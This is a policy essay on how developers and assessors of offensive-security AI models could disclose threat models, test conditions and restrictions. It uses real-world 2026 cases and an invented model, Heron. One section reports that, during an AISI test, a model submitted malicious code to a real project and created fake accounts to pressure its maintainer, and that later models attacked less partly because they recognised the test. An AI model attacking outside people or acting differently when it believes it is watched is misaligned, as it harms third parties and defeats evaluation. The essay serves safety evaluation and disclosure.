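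OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Because the four have different specialties, they are less likely to all miss the same problem, but a question outside all four scopes may go unexamined, and outsiders would find that hard to notice.

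Delaying publication of a finding can matter as much as redacting it. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be Critical. If an assessor had found a serious weakness in that time, a one-month delay would have kept the finding from the public until after the launch. A short delay is reasonable while a company fixes a specific flaw in its safeguards. It is harder to defend when the finding is that the tests were too weak, since publishing that would barely help an attacker.

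| Reviewer | Who sets the scope | Who pays | Access before release | What reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | The institute, within the access it gets | Taxpayers | Often, by agreement with the developer | Reports that the institute chooses to publish |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the access Anthropic has agreed to | Terms unclear; METR has traditionally relied on donations | Employee-like access | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
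| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI and each assessor together | Terms unclear | Within the agreed scope | Their own publications, after redactions and possible delays |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | State law | The developer | Not required | A redacted compliance report and summary |

Whether a developer pays its reviewer is one of the easier facts to disclose, and it matters because a reviewer who needs the next contract may soften a report. Reviewers can also depend on developers for access. METR now works inside both companies, so losing access to either would damage its research even if neither paid it. Public funding would solve that problem only if it came with a legal right of access.

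### When the test itself causes an incident

More testing also gives models more opportunities to do harm. In July 2026, while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

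AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A warning in the instructions is therefore a poor substitute for cutting off its access to the real internet. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less partly because they took the scenario for a test, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

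Capability tests require turning the safeguards off, but they don't always require a live connection to other people's systems. A simulated internet is safer but may miss skills that depend on real websites. The maintainer of the software project had no say in this trade-off.

AISI and Anthropic published their accounts in October, about three months after the test. The replays took time and made the report much more informative. But other evaluators were testing powerful models during those months, and a brief early warning could have prompted them to check their own connections.

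The state laws would probably not have required a report. California and New York define a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk, but here the model deceived an outside maintainer. New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. The duty to report also falls on developers, and a government institute was running this test.

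European officials are now trying to find out how far their rules apply. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about other incidents from the summer, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but both companies had intended these tests to stay in a controlled environment. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies once a model gets out of that environment.

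## What a public threat model and disclosure process would contain

The laws and commitments of 2026 let developers decide how much of their evidence outsiders see. Kohnfelder and Shostack proposed a more open practice for ordinary software in November 2025. They want the many companies that already write threat models for their own engineers to edit and publish them. They argue from experience and examples, and hope that later research will measure the effects and costs.

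### What carries over from ordinary software

The projects behind curl, Kubernetes (a system for running programs across many servers) and SecureDrop (which lets sources send documents to journalists) have published threat models. During the pandemic, Apple and Google published a list of risks and mitigations for their Covid exposure-notification system. Many objections to that system concerned designs that critics had only imagined, and the list gave people actual risks and mitigations to debate. In December 2026, by contrast, experts publicly guessed which cryptographic algorithms were weak, with no document to check their guesses against.

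The main benefit for customers is seeing which threats the supplier has dealt with and which it has left to them. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of two infusion pumps, one that sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud and one that lets the hospital choose where to store them. A hospital could spot the difference in a published diagram before choosing a pump. A threat model that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement comes too late for that choice, and few people ever review it. American medical-device makers already give threat models to their regulator, so publishing them should take little extra work.

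To prepare a threat model for publication, the company removes staff names, internal links and trade secrets, adds background that outsiders lack, and rereads the result as an attacker would. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise against cutting threats the company has fully mitigated, because readers couldn't tell whether anyone had considered them. At the extreme, such cuts would leave a single sentence stating that the company had mitigated every threat it found. The public verdict on Fable 5's safeguards was not much more informative, since it described them as "extraordinarily strong" without giving any results.

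Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that a published threat model describes how a company has secured a product, not how to break it. Many engineers will object that publishing it would help attackers. They reply that if a passage would help an attacker, the product probably has a real weakness, which the company should fix instead of hiding. In their experience, publishing conflicts with security only when a company writes its threat model after the product has shipped and can't fix a weakness without breaking compatibility with older versions.

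As with open design, this reply holds for the parts of an AI service that protect something, such as identity checks, monitoring and the storage of the weights. It is much weaker for the model's abilities, because the flaws the model finds are in other people's software and the developer can't fix them before publishing. Naming the kind of program in which the model finds the most flaws could put its users at risk.

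Kohnfelder and Shostack write mainly for customers, who can choose another product or add their own protections. But many of the people at risk from an offensive-security model will never use it, so its threat model has to be useful to non-users such as a hospital or a volunteer software maintainer. A software company gains from showing that it has its threats under control, but a developer that withholds a model may gain publicity from making the threat sound large. The developer's threat model therefore needs evidence that the danger is real and that the safeguards work.

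### Actors, targets, steps and the baseline

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows what a public threat model could look like. It describes nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states. In one scenario, a moderately skilled group breaks into a small company through a program exposed to the internet, steals its data and encrypts its files for ransom.

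Murray and colleagues divide each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or moving between machines. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step they include. They then estimate the expected harm in a year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises all four numbers by a fifth, the expected harm rises to about $41 million. A developer that reported only the success rate would show an increase from 2% to 2.4%.

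The estimates are rough. Nine human experts assessed the small-company ransomware scenario, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates at scale. With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline. In the small-company ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which also predate Mythos Preview.

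They publish the numbers anyway so that experts can find exactly where they disagree. Such numbers would have helped in the June dispute over Fable 5. The administration could have said whether it expected the jailbreak to attract more attackers, make each attack more likely to succeed or increase the damage, and Anthropic could have answered that point.

Their baseline is a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. To show marginal risk in late 2026, a developer also needs a second baseline, the best model attackers can already use. The comparison must be fair. Riegler and colleagues point out that under Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores zero only if a public tool can match its result in a reasonable time, in an equivalent harness and without extra expert help. A developer could use the same conditions when comparing whole models.

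The industry's guidance is more cautious about publishing such an account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the results of biological tests into tiers for the public, trusted networks, and the few people who must act on them. It puts "fully specified threat models" in the trusted-network tier, whereas Kohnfelder and Shostack would publish them. Under this scheme, when a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

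Much of this disagreement is about how much detail to publish. A complete biological threat model might name a pathogen and the hardest step in producing it, and an attacker could learn something new from that. A cyber threat model can describe steps from a catalogue that attackers have been able to read for years. Murray and colleagues published one of their baseline models in full, including the estimates. A developer could therefore publish the types of attacker and target and the general steps, and share the names of vulnerable products and the working methods only with reviewers.

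A developer's claim that a model is too dangerous to release needs published evidence that outsiders can review, because the claim keeps the model from defenders and may lead governments to restrict other models. This makes the Forum's rule for dangerous results harder to accept. The Forum reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, since there is then less to misuse and outsiders can review the claim better.

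### Test conditions, uncertainty and what would change the decision

The most useful template for the tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and they think it would be fairly simple to extend the standard to cybersecurity.

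Under STREAM, a developer names the exact version of the model it tested, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and how it scored the answers. Each of these details has mattered in a dispute over an offensive-security model. Readers who did not know that AISI had first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview could easily have concluded that GPT-5.5 was as capable as Mythos Preview. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against reporting results only with safeguards on, because the model will look less dangerous than it would after a jailbreak.

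Reports on offensive-security tests need some details that a standard for biology questions doesn't emphasise. The developer should describe the harness, give the budget for each attempt, state whether anyone was defending the target, and explain how testers confirmed that an attack worked. These additions follow from the disputes over Mythos Preview and are not part of STREAM.

McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a fairly easy multiple-choice test about laboratory work would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would only call for further tests, because answering such questions is easier than doing the work. A security version could ask the model to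 exploit old software flaws, given the source code and generous hints. A model that failed on all of them would be very unlikely to exploit new flaws unaided. If it succeeded, it would need harder tests.

After testing a model, the developer should also state what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. OpenAI released Astra two days after it concluded that the model was Critical, and outsiders do not know whether anyone at the company thought this was too little time.

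STREAM measures the quality of a report, not of the tests it describes. A developer could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, but readers would have enough information to notice. Outsiders can apply the standard without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses it to compare reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

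The account of safeguards should report how often skilled testers got past all the layers together, how much effort that took, and how soon the developer noticed. The developer can report all of this without publishing a working bypass.

### How little researchers disclose now

Academic researchers who build AI hacking tools have fewer commercial reasons for secrecy than developers do, but they also often disclose little about the risks. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examined how papers on these tools discuss ethics. Of the 54 papers covered in its 2026 revision, 57% acknowledged that attackers could also use the work, but only 15% reported a concrete step to reduce that danger. By comparison, 91% described protecting the researchers' own laboratory.

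Researchers evidently know how to think about threats, since nearly all of them considered what a tool might do to their own machines, but far fewer wrote down what it might do to other people's. Happe and Cito also found no case of researchers reporting a way round a model's safeguards to its provider. Some may have done so privately without mentioning it, but a reader of the papers can't tell. These reports matter because a provider can't fix a gap it doesn't know about. Happe and Cito's checklist for authors would at least make omissions easier for peer reviewers to notice.

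### The process, step by step

No developer follows the whole process described here. Most of its steps come from existing practices or published proposals, but their order and combination are new, as are the details identified below as additions.

The process starts when a model crosses a threshold that the developer published before testing it. OpenAI's Critical level is such a threshold. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) quotes, the company aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The company is not obliged to do so, and it decides for itself whether the risk is unmitigated. The synthesis makes this warning compulsory. It also adds a separate trigger for dangerous findings, because the cryptographic weaknesses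 would have needed careful handling even if a weak model had found them.

The developer then privately tells the people who can fix the problem. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings in which developers tell governments about a new capability or threat. If the problem is a flaw, the developer must also tell the maintainers quickly. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) argues that a private warning may need to go out before anyone has written a patch or independently confirmed the flaw. Publication should require a stricter check and separate permission. A person, not an AI system, should authorise each disclosure.

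The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already sets a timetable for a related kind of report. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days, according to *Policy Pulse*. A developer could use the same timetable to warn governments about a model. For a weakness with no single maintainer, the synthesis adds a notice to the relevant standards body and a few outside specialists.

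The developer tells the public within a week that it is withholding a model. Google's Project Zero has done this for individual flaws since July 2025, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. One entry in its *Reporting Transparency* list shows only that the team reported something in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the 90-day deadline is 28 January 2027. The equivalent notice for a withheld model would give the kind of ability, the main test result, the date of the decision, the reviewers and the date the restriction ends.

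Independent reviewers then repeat the most important tests, as AISI did with Mythos Preview, and receive the details that the developer can't publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the reviewers write a public statement about these details for the developer to include in its report. Happe and colleagues propose boards that would judge, before the makers of a new security model publish it, whether it could spread dangerous abilities. They take this idea from the oversight of dangerous biological research. In the synthesis, reviewers also choose which findings to check, since a developer will naturally offer its best ones. They don't need to check many, because if one finding in ten were false, 30 chosen at random would all be real only about 4% of the time.

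The process would give vetted defenders access under published rules. Anthropic already publishes the tiers of its verification programme. The main addition would be a right to appeal to someone outside the company, who would have to answer by a deadline. A hospital that was refused access could then argue that the developer had misjudged its work, and the published results of appeals would show whether the rules were excluding legitimate defenders.

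The restriction lapses on a fixed date unless the developer renews it. Project Zero similarly includes the deadline in its first message to a vendor about a flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019). *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to argue for giving defenders temporary early access, rather than immediate release or an embargo. Some of its inputs came from language models acting as experts, a method that gave much lower estimates of harm than people did in the comparison by Murray and colleagues. Its case for a limited window is therefore more useful than any exact length it might suggest.

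When a restriction lapses, the developer should move to the next wider form of access, such as a public service with safeguards, rather than release the weights, which it could never undo. To renew the restriction, the developer would have to publish an updated threat model and show that wider access would still help attackers significantly more than defenders. The second condition resembles the test that Happe and colleagues suggest for withholding a security tool. The renewal rule is part of the synthesis. It lets the developer continue a justified restriction but prevents one from continuing only because nobody has reviewed it.

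Finally, the developer publishes an account of what it found, what maintainers fixed and what remains open. Software advisories already do this for single flaws. STREAM asks developers to predict how their models will perform in the near future, and the account could compare those predictions with what happened. If a developer expected rivals to catch up within a year and they took two months, readers should know that before they judge its next warning.

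### One invented model

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron. Before testing it, the company announced that it would withhold any model that could write working exploits for more than 5 of 40 recently patched browser flaws. Heron writes working exploits for 14. It also reports 300 suspected flaws in open-source software. The company withholds Heron for 180 days but gives vetted defenders access. The table shows who would learn what. All figures here and in the table are invented.

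| | Public now | Reviewers only | Public later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers and targets | Criminals without exploit-writing skills; people who use unpatched browsers | Intelligence about particular groups | Any confirmed attacks that used Heron |
| Steps of harm | Heron writes the exploit; the attacker must still reach victims and avoid detection | The exploits, and the step that Heron found hardest | Technical accounts, once most users have the patches |
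| Baseline | The best public model solved 3 of the 40 with the same harness and budget | Results for each flaw | A new comparison at renewal |
| Test conditions | Exact version, attempts, budget, safeguards off, no defenders | The harness and prompts | More detail once public models do as well |
| Findings | 300 suspected flaws, a hash for each, and the number reported | Full details; reviewers check 30 at random | Each flaw after its patch or deadline |
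| Safeguards | The layers of protection, and how often and how quickly testers got past them | Working bypasses | Bypasses after repair |
| Uncertainty | A success rate of 35%, with a range of about 22% to 50% | Experts' individual estimates and reasons | Which predictions came true |
| Access | Who qualifies, how long a decision takes, how to appeal | Disputed applications | Numbers of rejections, successful appeals and accounts closed for misuse |
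| End of the restriction | Day 180, or earlier if a public model solves 12 of the 40 | Evidence for a renewal | The decision and the reasons for it |

On the day of the notice, a hospital would learn that unpatched browsers had become more dangerous and could give patching them higher priority. A rival researcher could challenge the comparison with public models by running the same kind of test. An attacker would learn that AI can exploit browser flaws, which has been public since April 2026, but not which flaws or how to exploit them.

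The early end date protects defenders from a restriction that no longer works. If a public model solved 12 of the 40 flaws on day 70, attackers would have a close substitute for Heron, and most of the reason for withholding it would be gone. The company could still argue for a renewal, for instance because Heron had become much better than the public model at another task, but it would have to publish the new result, and readers could see that the reason for the restriction had changed.

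Heron's 300 findings would follow a separate timetable from the model's release. Even if Heron became public on day 180, a maintainer with an unfinished patch might need a short extension for that flaw. Nor would the company have to release Heron because a flaw it found became public on day 90.

### Objections

Any notice gives attackers some information, though they may not be able to use it. Project Zero's public list is the closest test of whether they can. SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy* reported that the policy was not expected to affect the exploitation of new flaws. The team was still updating the list more than 15 months after the trial began, which suggests that Google has not seen serious harm but doesn't measure it. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the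 change.

Kohnfelder and Shostack point to Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, where secrecy presumably mattered a great deal but did not stop the Stuxnet attack. The example shows that a determined attacker can overcome secrecy, though secrecy may still help against weaker attackers or over a shorter time. Their example of banknotes is more useful here. Printers keep some anti-forgery features secret, but the existence of such features is public knowledge, and the notes would still be hard to copy if the features themselves became public. A developer can likewise disclose that it uses hidden monitoring without revealing what triggers it.

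The objection holds when a single name would narrow an attacker's search and defenders could not fix the weakness in time. This may be true of the name of a weak cryptographic algorithm. The developer should then give reviewers the name, and say in the public notice that it has withheld the name and why. Omitting the name without explanation can backfire because, as Kohnfelder and Shostack warn, leaving out a real, unsolved threat is itself a hint to attackers.

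Reviewers may also become too close to the companies they depend on for access, and a government agency may have its own reasons for secrecy. In summer 2026 PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the White House had decided on its tests of AI models' cyber abilities without disclosing the methods, the benchmarks or how it would share the results. A company whose model passed such a test could offer the public no evidence beyond the government's statement that it had passed.

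Two reviewers with different funders would reduce this problem, particularly if each published its disagreements with the other and with the developer. People other than the reviewers should also be able to detect a bad decision, and the public part of the threat model lets them do so. If reviewers approved Heron's restriction although a public model already solved 13 of the 40 flaws, anyone who had read the published condition could see the mistake.

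Companies will worry that rivals gain from what they publish. Kohnfelder and Shostack think a company that copies a competitor's threat model mostly harms itself, since the copy won't match its own product. That is true of safeguards, but a rival could learn more from a detailed account of how testers got the best performance out of a model. The Frontier Model Forum's experts disagreed about whether developers should publish those methods. The Forum suggests that a developer could report the hours spent and the general approach, such as tool use, without the specifics. That would be enough to show whether the testers made a serious effort.

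Competing AI developers also already share some of this information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing* describes an agreement that Forum members signed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". If direct competitors can have such information, commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep all of it from hospitals and maintainers.

The effort required is a more serious problem for small developers. Murray and colleagues' method needed 50 estimates from each expert for one scenario, in a process that takes weeks or months. They approached 43 experts to recruit nine. A small company could not repeat that for every model and shouldn't have to. It could instead start from a published scenario and explain only how its own model changes the estimates.

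Reporting takes much less work than modelling. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and found that developers could meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for reports on in-house models, which is meant to satisfy three sets of rules, including Europe's code. A developer could write one such report and publish an edited version.

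The amount of work should also depend on what the model can do. The Apertus project needed only a short test by an outside company, because its models were of little use to attackers. A small developer whose model came close to Heron's results would need a full review, which public or industry money could pay for. Without that money, the developer might publish the weights after a weak assessment or withhold the model without explaining why, and either mistake would mostly harm other people.
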